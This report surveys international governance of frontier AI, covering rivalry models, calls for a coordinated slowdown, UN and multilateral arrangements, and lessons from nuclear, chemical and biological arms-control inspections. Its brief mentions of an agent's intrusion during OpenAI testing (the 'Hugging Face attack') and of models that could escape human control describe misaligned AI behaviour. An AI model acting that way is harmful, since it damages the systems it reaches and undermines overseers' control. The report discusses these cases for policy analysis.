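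Each state therefore needs a way to reassure the other. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, say governments can constrain how developers build and deploy frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit. If they are right, verification would help even when fear of disaster is enough to deter cheating, because it would give each state evidence that the other was holding back. Mutual restraint is then a sensible aim for both governments, but the model does not predict that they will achieve it.

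RAND's model adds a step before any agreement, in which each of two states decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. The states then choose repeatedly whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. Sytsma and Moon find that fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating but does not stop a state that mainly wants to reach AGI first. They also argue that a government cannot prove to a rival that it is keeping a promise if it cannot see what its own companies are doing.

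National regulation therefore helps lay the groundwork for a treaty. Audits and incident reports like those Illinois requires could give American officials evidence to show other governments, and Sytsma and Moon also recommend licensing and registers of computing power. They suggest helping a rival build its own oversight, because the feasibility of an agreement depends on the more reluctant state.

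### Calls for a coordinated slowdown

Several people inside the industry now want governments to act together. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, his two main reasons are that AI's growing ability to build better AI could take progress beyond human control, and that the Hugging Face attack showed how badly agents can already behave.

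Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives independent evaluators continuing access to check its safety practices and models.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked development, with government help where necessary.
- Democratic governments seek cooperation with authoritarian states where feasible, while recognising how hard it is to verify compliance.

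Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. Amodei admitted that cooperation with authoritarian governments would be much harder, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. AI company employees also called for international coordination in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Both appeals fit the argument from rivalry, since a company or country that slows down alone may fall behind.

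Elon Musk, who runs xAI, doubted that research would slow but thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during OpenAI's own testing.

Altman and Amodei asked for international cooperation at the United Nations in September 2026, but President Trump rejected it in his speech there, according to The Indian Express.

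### National interests and timing

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht thinks governments are very unlikely to agree on serious preventive rules. The United States can regulate its own developers whenever it wants, so it needs little from other countries. Washington would distrust any scheme led by China. The American and Chinese governments would also have to let outsiders near secrets about models and chips that they consider vital to national security. Countries such as Britain and Germany have little leverage over either power, and a proposal from them might look like an attempt to catch up.

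Leicht also thinks diplomacy is too slow. Negotiators might start with deepfakes or jobs, then find that their leaders now worry more about cyberattacks and want to renegotiate everything. He cites the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical law on product safety and nearly failed once AI became politically important.

Leicht expects governments to make narrow agreements after something has gone wrong. His examples include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which the naval powers signed only when Britain could no longer afford the arms race and America had little need for more ships. Another is the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme. It addressed one danger from one country and won Chinese and Russian support, but it did not last. To prepare, Leicht wants experts to brief less well-informed governments and draft short proposals that leaders could adopt separately in a crisis.

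Events since then partly support him. After the incidents of summer 2026, the United States and China agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither has enforcement or verification. Such a narrow agreement could help with intrusions like the one in Australia, because governments can learn from one case before the next. It would be a poor response to a disaster worth −10 in the model, because an agreement made afterwards could not undo the disaster.

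Leicht's objection about incentives is more convincing as a forecast than as a reason to stop preparing. Miotti, who proposes an international ban on superintelligence, argues that no country has an interest in anyone building a system that could overpower that country's security forces. If governments believed this, much of the rivalry between them would disappear, but they would need to be convinced before they accepted the burdens Leicht describes.

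### Whether companies or countries can slow down alone

David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, thinks Amodei and Altman need no agreement to slow down. In a 13 September post quoted in Townhall (2026), he told them to "go ahead" and do so, because their companies have a duopoly at the frontier. He said they also have commercial reasons to be careful already, since customers dislike unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack could bring huge liability claims. He suspected them of using the danger to win regulation that suits them, and thought China was very unlikely to join a global agreement.

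Either company could delay its next model tomorrow, as Sacks says, but it would risk losing customers to the other, or to Google or xAI, while it waited. He says the easiest solution is for the companies to agree not to build superintelligence, but he mocks the idea that they need relief from antitrust law. Antitrust law may forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back products, so Congress might have to permit such an agreement.

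Sacks's point about China also conflicts with his advice to the companies. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes his earlier remark that America was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counted. If that is true, a voluntary slowdown by the two leading American companies would hurt the country as well as the companies.

The drawback of a US slowdown may be smaller than it looks. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines how much Chinese developers rely on American progress. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trail by about seven months on average. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese developers, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation, which means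 training a model on another model's outputs, cuts that lead in half, by about 6.5 months.

On these figures, Chinese models would trail by nearly twice as long without distillation. Chinese developers also save money by using methods and training data that American companies have already tested. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy.

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it. Longer delays before release might preserve the lead or even widen it. These estimates rely on little evidence about distillation, and Chinese developers are closest to the frontier in writing software, the skill that may matter most for automating AI research. Even so, a payoff of 0 for a state that restrains itself alone may be too low for the United States. If the true payoff were above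 1, America would do better by slowing down even while China raced.

The United States has more freedom to regulate without waiting for a treaty, but only while its lead in AI lasts. A long pause would need Chinese cooperation.

### The cost of delay

A slowdown could also postpone cures and other benefits. Amodei accepts this and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

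Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If a one-year slowdown meant that an advance that would halve those deaths came a year later, about 5 million more people would die. To save as many lives on average, the slowdown would have to cut the chance of a disaster that killed all 8 billion people by about 0.06 percentage points. If the disaster would kill 80 million, the cut would have to be about 6 percentage points. Much of the disagreement about slowing down therefore depends on how bad a disaster people expect and how much a delay would reduce the danger.

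The countries that benefit most from new treatments may have no frontier AI developer and little influence over decisions to restrict AI development. Governments could reduce the harm to these countries by limiting the training of more capable models while letting hospitals and researchers keep using existing ones.

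## What existing international arrangements can require

No international body now has the job of stopping a dangerous training run or sending inspectors to a developer. Governments have set up many AI bodies and agreements since 2021, but most exist to give advice or hold meetings. Any duties they set for developers are voluntary.

An agreement's legal form largely determines what it can require of governments. A treaty binds the states that consent to it, usually by ratifying it, or formally accepting it after signing. In a declaration, governments state a common position without taking on a legal obligation. Most of the agreements governments reached in autumn 2026 are declarations.

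### Bodies that advise

The main advisory body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Governments promised the panel in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding 2024 agreement, and the General Assembly set it up in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

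The panel reviews existing research and publishes an annual report on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. Under its founding resolution, the reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The panel has no right to see a developer's test results, so it depends on what companies and outside researchers publish and might not learn that a company had started a dangerous training run.

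The panel released a preliminary report in July 2026. According to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), the report presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that in September the panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after the attack on Hugging Face. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI.

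Scientific advice can lead to law, as it did when governments agreed a climate treaty in 1992, two years after the UN's climate panel published its first report. But the AI panel has no treaty negotiation to inform, only a yearly meeting that receives its reports.

Members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. UNESCO also offers them a method for assessing whether they are ready to use AI responsibly.

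### Bodies that bring governments together

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to every UN member. Governments, companies, academics and campaign groups met for the first one in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the next is due in New York in 2027. Participants exchange views but do not negotiate binding rules.

Countries also disagree about what the problem is. Renata Dwan, who worked on the Global Digital Compact, said on the *Global Dispatches* podcast that some developing countries had resisted discussing AI safety because they suspected richer countries would use safety as a reason to deny them the technology. She now sees more agreement that governments need to manage the risks.

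In November 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over American and EU objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the text, which calls for wider access for developing countries and opposes a monopoly by a few companies and states. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that the full Assembly was to consider it in December. The Assembly's approval would be a political statement, because such resolutions do not bind states or companies.

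#### The Security Council briefing

The UN Security Council has much stronger powers. Under the UN Charter, every member state must carry out the Council's decisions, and the Council can order inspections or economic sanctions if it finds a threat to international peace. In 2004, for example, it required every state to prohibit terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could in principle require every state to control frontier training too. But the United States and China can each veto such a decision, as can Britain, France and Russia.

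On 23 September 2026, the Council heard from Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Bengio and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. The three executives asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. The American representative opposed global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Council that "you cannot govern a technology you do not understand". China's representative called for limits and close cooperation.

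In IPS Journal, a former chief of staff at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, criticised the Council's choice of speakers and complained that it hardly discussed jobs, inequality or children's mental health. Apart from the representatives of member states, no women spoke, nor did anyone from the Global South or civil society. Bengio was the only speaker from outside the industry, although the Council could also have invited Ressa.

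The criticism of the speakers is fair. Altman and Amodei could explain what their models do, and Delangue could describe the attack on his company, but all three run businesses that new rules would affect. The complaint about the choice of subjects is weaker, because the Council is responsible for peace and security, while other UN bodies deal with employment and health.

#### Smaller groups

The G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 as part of its Hiroshima Process. Its leaders met in Evian, France, in June 2026, a few days after the US government cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models. Altman told them that an "international forum" should draw up rules, according to SecurityWeek. Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* reports that they did not agree on a joint declaration, but that French President Emmanuel Macron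 said several democracies would build a platform for common AI standards.

On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, describes it as an independent intergovernmental body with its headquarters in Shanghai. It aims to promote cooperation and guide AI development in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction". None of the aims the article lists involves testing models or disciplining companies.

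The US–China dialogue includes only two countries, but nearly all frontier developers are based in them. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency system for the two governments to notify each other of serious AI incidents. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the system was not yet working in mid-November, and the governments still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said the two sides would use talks in Shenzhen that month to work out how to warn each other and share ways of testing advanced models.

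Such a system could stop one government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. It would depend on the developer telling its own government promptly, and neither government has promised to let the other investigate.

### Agreements that set duties

#### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can also join the treaty. The United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU have signed it, but signing does not oblige a state to apply it. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, to take effect.

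Article 3 requires a state to apply the convention to its own authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For other companies, the state need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can apply the convention's main obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it will do. A state with a light national AI law could argue that the law already meets this requirement.

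The exceptions matter even more for frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and a state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. Research on AI systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention would therefore not cover most training runs, though it might cover a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack if the intrusion exposed people's private data.

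States that join the convention must set up national oversight and report to a conference of the parties, where they discuss how the convention is working. They must try to settle disagreements with each other about its meaning peacefully. The convention does not create an inspectorate or a court that can fine a developer.

#### Promises by companies

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu. Each promised to decide what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risk it could not keep below that level.

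This is the closest an international text comes to stopping a training run, but each company sets its own limit and judges whether its model has crossed it. Governments at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, described the Seoul promises as voluntary in a statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada.

Macron obtained a further set of promises on 9 November 2026. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Developers promise to disclose known risks and provide ways to shut their models down, according to Libnanews (2026). Evaluators would look for malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory would list the non-sensitive results. Libnanews notes that the French presidency's announcement includes no timetable or sanctions.

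*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten companies that signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The countries that signed are France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The United States did not sign, although Bessent took part, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Macron, however, said he had secured commitments "from everyone", according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026).

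The French safety group CeSIA says the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, and the signatories did not agree on a shared limit on risk. The Seoul text is stronger on stopping a dangerous model, and more of the leading developers signed it. The Paris Call could still improve on Seoul if the common framework let outsiders compare different companies' tests.

#### Declarations by governments

On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway led a declaration that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. Its original supporters were 20 countries and the EU, according to The Indian Express's *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*. They included Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but not the United States, China or India. More than 30 countries now back the declaration, according to [Re]Group Playbook, a UN Foundation newsletter.

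The supporters ask developers to test models before release and give independent evaluators access, and they ask governments to build common safety standards. IPS Journal describes this as a call for an international agency to oversee frontier AI, but The Indian Express and [Re]Group Playbook describe a more cautious text, in which governments would use existing UN bodies while exploring whether they need a new institution.

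The United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow.

This declaration protects the supply of AI from hostile countries but does not cover harm to people from AI. The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), covers technologies whose theft would give hostile actors a military, intelligence or economic advantage, and infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and networks. Its definition of sensitive technology includes software and knowledge, so the signatories could use it to press developers to guard their model weights, but it places no duty on developers. Guancha's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进*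 (2026) notes that the signatories have not agreed on a common list of controlled technologies or binding export limits.

The signatories plan working groups on five subjects, including supply chains and the security of AI. China objects to the whole arrangement. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls it "an exclusive small circle".

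Voluntary rules can stay voluntary for a long time. The UN first convened experts on state behaviour in cyberspace in 2004, and the 11 norms they agreed on in 2015 are still not binding. Talks on autonomous weapons are also slow, although they take place under an existing treaty on conventional weapons. On 21 November 2026, the treaty's 128 member states agreed to work towards an accord by 2028. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one. Because the members decide by consensus, a single state can block a proposal. Any accord would regulate weapons rather than the general-purpose models that might control them.

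### Whether anyone could stop a training run

Suppose a company in Texas starts training a model that several members of the UN panel think could escape human control. The panel could publish a warning, and governments could discuss it at the next Global Dialogue, perhaps months later. Chinese officials could raise it with American officials. If the company had signed the Paris Call, it would have promised to build a way to shut the model down, but its own executives would decide whether to shut it down.

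None of these steps would give an outsider the right to enter the company's data centre. Several countries have AI safety or security institutes that test models and compare methods, and Britain and Japan offered their institutes' expertise at the Paris meeting. But an institute needs either the developer's consent or a national law that compels access. Other governments would face the same obstacle if the company were in China.

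The Security Council could order the American government to stop the training run in Texas, but the United States could veto the order. The European Commission's power over the EU market does not let it halt the run. The run would stop only if the company or an American authority chose to stop it.

### Whether overlapping groups help

Small groups of countries can act without waiting for every other country to agree. The United States and China can warn each other about an accident, and countries that make chips can protect their factories, without a UN vote. IPS Journal gives the example of the Financial Action Task Force, which a few governments created in 1989 to combat money laundering. Many other countries later adopted its standards, partly because banks are wary of countries it lists as high-risk.

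Different groups of countries can also handle different issues. When more than 50 countries negotiated rules for civil aviation in Chicago in 1944, they agreed on technical standards but not on who could fly which routes, which they left mostly to deals between pairs of countries. Similarly, governments could agree on how to report AI incidents while still disagreeing about chip exports.

The danger is that states join whichever group asks least of them. The United States signed the San Francisco Declaration, which requires nothing of its developers, but not the Paris Call, which calls on them to accept common evaluation. China can present its Shanghai organisation as proof that it supports global governance, without opening its developers to inspection. Poorer countries also have fewer officials to send to the groups' meetings, so they have less influence over the rules.

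Overlap does little harm when groups do different jobs. Singapore, for example, supports the Finland–Norway declaration and also signed the San Francisco one. Overlap becomes harmful when two groups set competing standards for the same thing, such as safety tests, because a developer can then choose the easier test and advertise that it passed. The problem is small now because no group imposes a duty burdensome enough for developers to want to escape it. It would grow if one group made its tests compulsory, unless its members refused to admit models that had passed only a weaker test. The San Francisco signatories could also supply chips only to developers that accept safety tests, but they have not proposed this.

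| Arrangement | Advises | Convenes | Sets duties | Inspects | Penalises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Global Dialogue | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| UN Security Council | No | Yes | Could bind states, subject to veto | Could order it, subject to veto | Could impose sanctions, subject to veto |
| Council of Europe convention | No | Yes, the states that join | Binding on states that ratify, once in force | No | No |
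| World AI Cooperation Organization | No | Yes | None reported for developers | None reported | None reported |
| US–China dialogue | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Seoul commitments | No | No | Voluntary, for companies | No | No |
| Paris Call | No | Yes | Voluntary, for companies and states | No | No |
| Finland–Norway declaration | No | No | Requests only | No | No |
| San Francisco Declaration | No | Yes, through planned working groups | None for developers | No | No |

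## How treaties control nuclear, chemical and biological technology

International inspectors have checked nuclear material since the 1960s and chemical plants since 1997, but no AI body can send inspectors into a developer's data centre. People who want an international AI agency often cite these inspections as a precedent, though their record is mixed. Nuclear inspectors missed one secret weapons programme and detected another that nobody then stopped. The treaty on biological weapons has no inspectors.

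### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to control nuclear technology was also the most ambitious. In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, how to prevent a nuclear arms race. Their answer came largely from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that they wanted an international authority to hold a worldwide monopoly over most of the field, and that they relied more on this ownership than on inspection.

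Ownership by the authority would make inspection easier. If only the authority could run enrichment plants, an inspector could show a violation just by finding another plant, without having to prove that a legal plant was secretly serving an illegal purpose. The speech that presented the plan, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), calls such a plant's operation "an unambiguous danger signal". The authority would also do its own research on atomic explosives, because its staff could not recognise misuse unless they knew as much as the people they were checking.

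Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, gave that speech at the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He had added penalties, which the consultants had left out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Under his proposal, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishment for a violation. He argued that there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months.

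Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban nuclear weapons and only then discuss how to check compliance. His text also required the destruction of existing bombs, according to a telegram from the American embassy in Moscow signed by Smith (1946). Gromyko refused to give up the veto.

Each proposal protected the country that made it. Baruch's plan would have let the United States keep its bombs until the control system worked, while the Soviet Union opened its territory to foreign surveyors. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check for a Soviet bomb program, which already existed.

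The UN's atomic energy commission adopted the American plan by ten votes to none on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call its failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. The American and Soviet governments mistrusted each other, had conflicting interests around the world and expected different things from the talks. By mid-1946, the American administration had lost any hope it had of an agreement. Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital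 Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely without necessarily believing an agreement was possible or desirable.

### The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has a much smaller job. It grew out of President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which he offered other countries help with nuclear energy. Countries own their reactors and uranium, and the agency promotes peaceful uses and checks that nobody diverts material to weapons. At first it checked only the sites and supplies that particular agreements covered.

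The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, made these checks general. It rests on a bargain:

- States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them, and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material.
- In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and states that have the technology promise to share it.
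- The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons, but must not help others get them and must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

Those five are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which are also the permanent members of the Security Council. They accept inspection only at civilian sites that they offer. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons.

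*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates several systems of oversight against principles from political theory. It describes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as "structural domination" because states without nuclear weapons have little say over how its rules are enforced against them. The ratings are one person's judgement, but those states have made the same complaint for decades.

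Most countries without nuclear weapons joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Few had a realistic prospect of building a bomb, many feared that a neighbour would, and they wanted access to civilian reactors. President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them in 2026. The treaty is only part of the reason, since American military protection also gave countries such as Germany and Japan less reason to want their own.

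### How nuclear safeguards work

Safeguards are a form of accounting backed by measurement. For a plant that handles plutonium, the process has six steps:

1. The state gives the agency the plant's design and a list of its nuclear material, then reports what enters and leaves.
2. The agency audits these reports against the plant's own records and against what other states say they have shipped there.
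3. Inspectors count containers, weigh some of them, measure their radiation and send samples to a laboratory near Vienna. They seal containers and install cameras, so that they can tell later whether anyone has moved something.
4. Analysts compare the accounts with the measurements and look for discrepancies.
5. If the state cannot explain a serious discrepancy, the agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, decides whether it has broken its obligations.
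6. The Board can report the state to the Security Council, which may impose sanctions.

The fourth step is to calculate the material unaccounted for, which is the opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments, minus the closing stock. Suppose the plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships out 190 kg. It should have 510 kg left. If inspectors measure 507 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

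The agency judges such a gap against a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. For plutonium this is 8 kg, compared with about 6 kg in the Nagasaki bomb. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of separated plutonium within about a month.

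Measurement error limits what inspectors can detect at large plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with an error of 1 percent, its accounts could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if none has been stolen. At a plant of that size, the agency has to measure more often and depend more on seals and cameras.

The last two steps are political. Wasil (2024) stresses in the Lawfare article *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the IAEA cannot punish anyone. In 2002, an Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites in Iran. The IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in 2005, and the Security Council imposed sanctions in 2006. Those sanctions helped bring about the 2015 deal, in which Iran accepted limits and wider inspections. The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. In June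 2025, the Board again found Iran in breach, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day.

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) reject the nuclear model for AI but call the inspectors' safeguards "extraordinarily successful". They name two exceptions, a failure of detection in Iraq and a failure to get North Korea to change course.

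#### Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. The fuel they found matched Iraq's declarations. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at other sites, with equipment and material it had never declared.

The agency discovered how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. It already had the legal right to request special inspections of undeclared sites but had not used it in Iraq. In its routine work, the agency checked only whether declared material was missing, not whether a state had declared everything it possessed.

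The International Atomic Energy Agency's Board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997 to fix weaknesses in its earlier inspection rules. A state that accepts the protocol must also declare its uranium mines, its manufacture of enrichment equipment and its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust, because enrichment leaves particles that are very hard to clean away.

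More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary. Iran applied it under the 2015 deal and stopped in 2021.

#### North Korea

Inspectors found signs that North Korea was violating the NPT, but governments failed to make it comply. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. Laboratory analysis suggested that it had done so several times, so it probably had more plutonium than it admitted. When the International Atomic Energy Agency asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

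North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty one day before the notice expired, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its reactors. That agreement broke down in 2002 over American claims that North Korea was secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled international inspectors that December and announced its withdrawal again in January 2003.

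Article X of the NPT lets a state leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" endanger its supreme interests. When North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, it claimed it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had served the rest in 1993. The IAEA's Board of Governors reported North Korea to the Security Council that February, but the Council imposed no sanctions until after the country's first nuclear test in October 2006. By then North Korea had made plutonium for bombs in the reactor it had run as a treaty member.

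### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same ban on possessing chemical weapons to all 193 members. States that had stocks had to destroy them while inspectors watched. Declared stocks worldwide originally totalled more than 70,000 tonnes, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023.

The harder problem is that industry uses many of the same chemicals. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ink but can be turned into mustard gas. The convention therefore bans any toxic chemical, including one nobody has invented yet, unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose and in an amount suited to that purpose. It also sorts the best-known weapons chemicals and their ingredients into three lists. The most dangerous chemicals, which have few peaceful uses, face the tightest limits, while those that industry uses in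 bulk face lighter checks.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments collect declarations from companies that handle listed chemicals above set amounts and pass them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. OPCW inspectors visit roughly 200 industrial sites a year to check that each plant makes what its owner declared and that none of the most dangerous chemicals are present. Companies accept this partly because the convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries outside it.

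Any member can also request a challenge inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory. The suspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, and it cannot refuse them entry. It can protect secrets by covering equipment, removing papers and logging off computers. The OPCW's Executive Council can block a request only by a three-quarters vote.

No member has requested a challenge inspection in nearly 30 years. A government that asks for one and finds nothing is embarrassed, may reveal how its spies work, and invites a similar request against itself. The threat of an inspection may still deter some cheating, but probably only weakly, because governments have become so reluctant to request one.

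#### Syria and Russia

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by mid-2014 ships had taken them abroad for destruction. However, Syria did not declare everything, and its forces used sarin and chlorine again.

In 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN team that was identifying the attackers. OPCW members voted the following year to let their own inspectors assign blame, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Wasil notes that Russia's support for Syria prevented stronger action in the Security Council. After the government fell in December 2024, Syria's new rulers invited inspectors to look for what remained, at possibly 100 or more suspected sites.

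The same problem arose in Russia, a stronger country. As in Iraq, inspectors verified what the state declared. The OPCW confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared chemical weapons. Six months later, someone used Novichok, a nerve agent the Soviet Union had developed, to poison a former Russian spy in England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. In 2024, the United States also accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, but Wasil found no official OPCW investigation of that charge.

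### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and bans biological weapons completely, but it did not create an inspection body. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council. Members exchange voluntary reports about their laboratories, which are collected by a support office in Geneva with a staff of a few people, compared with about 2,500 at the IAEA.

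The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of it operated inside Biopreparat, a civilian drug and vaccine organisation set up around the time the country was joining the treaty. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and outsiders had no right to inspect the site. The Soviet Union would have vetoed any action on a complaint to the Security Council. The West learned how big the programme was from a scientist who defected in 1989.

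In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States withdrew its support in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that visits would rarely catch a determined cheat but might expose military research and drug companies' secrets. The first point is hard to dismiss, because the same steel tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, staff can sterilise it in hours, and a vial of bacteria is enough to restart production. But declarations and visits might have made it harder to explain away a site like Biopreparat's, which had far more capacity than its civilian work needed.

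### How AI compares

| Feature | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countable material | Plutonium and enriched uranium, in kilograms | Listed chemicals, often in tonnes | Very little, because organisms grow | Chips; nothing comparable for weights |
| Ease of copying | Each bomb needs new material | Each batch needs new ingredients | Easy for someone who has the organism and the skill | Almost free for someone who has the weights |
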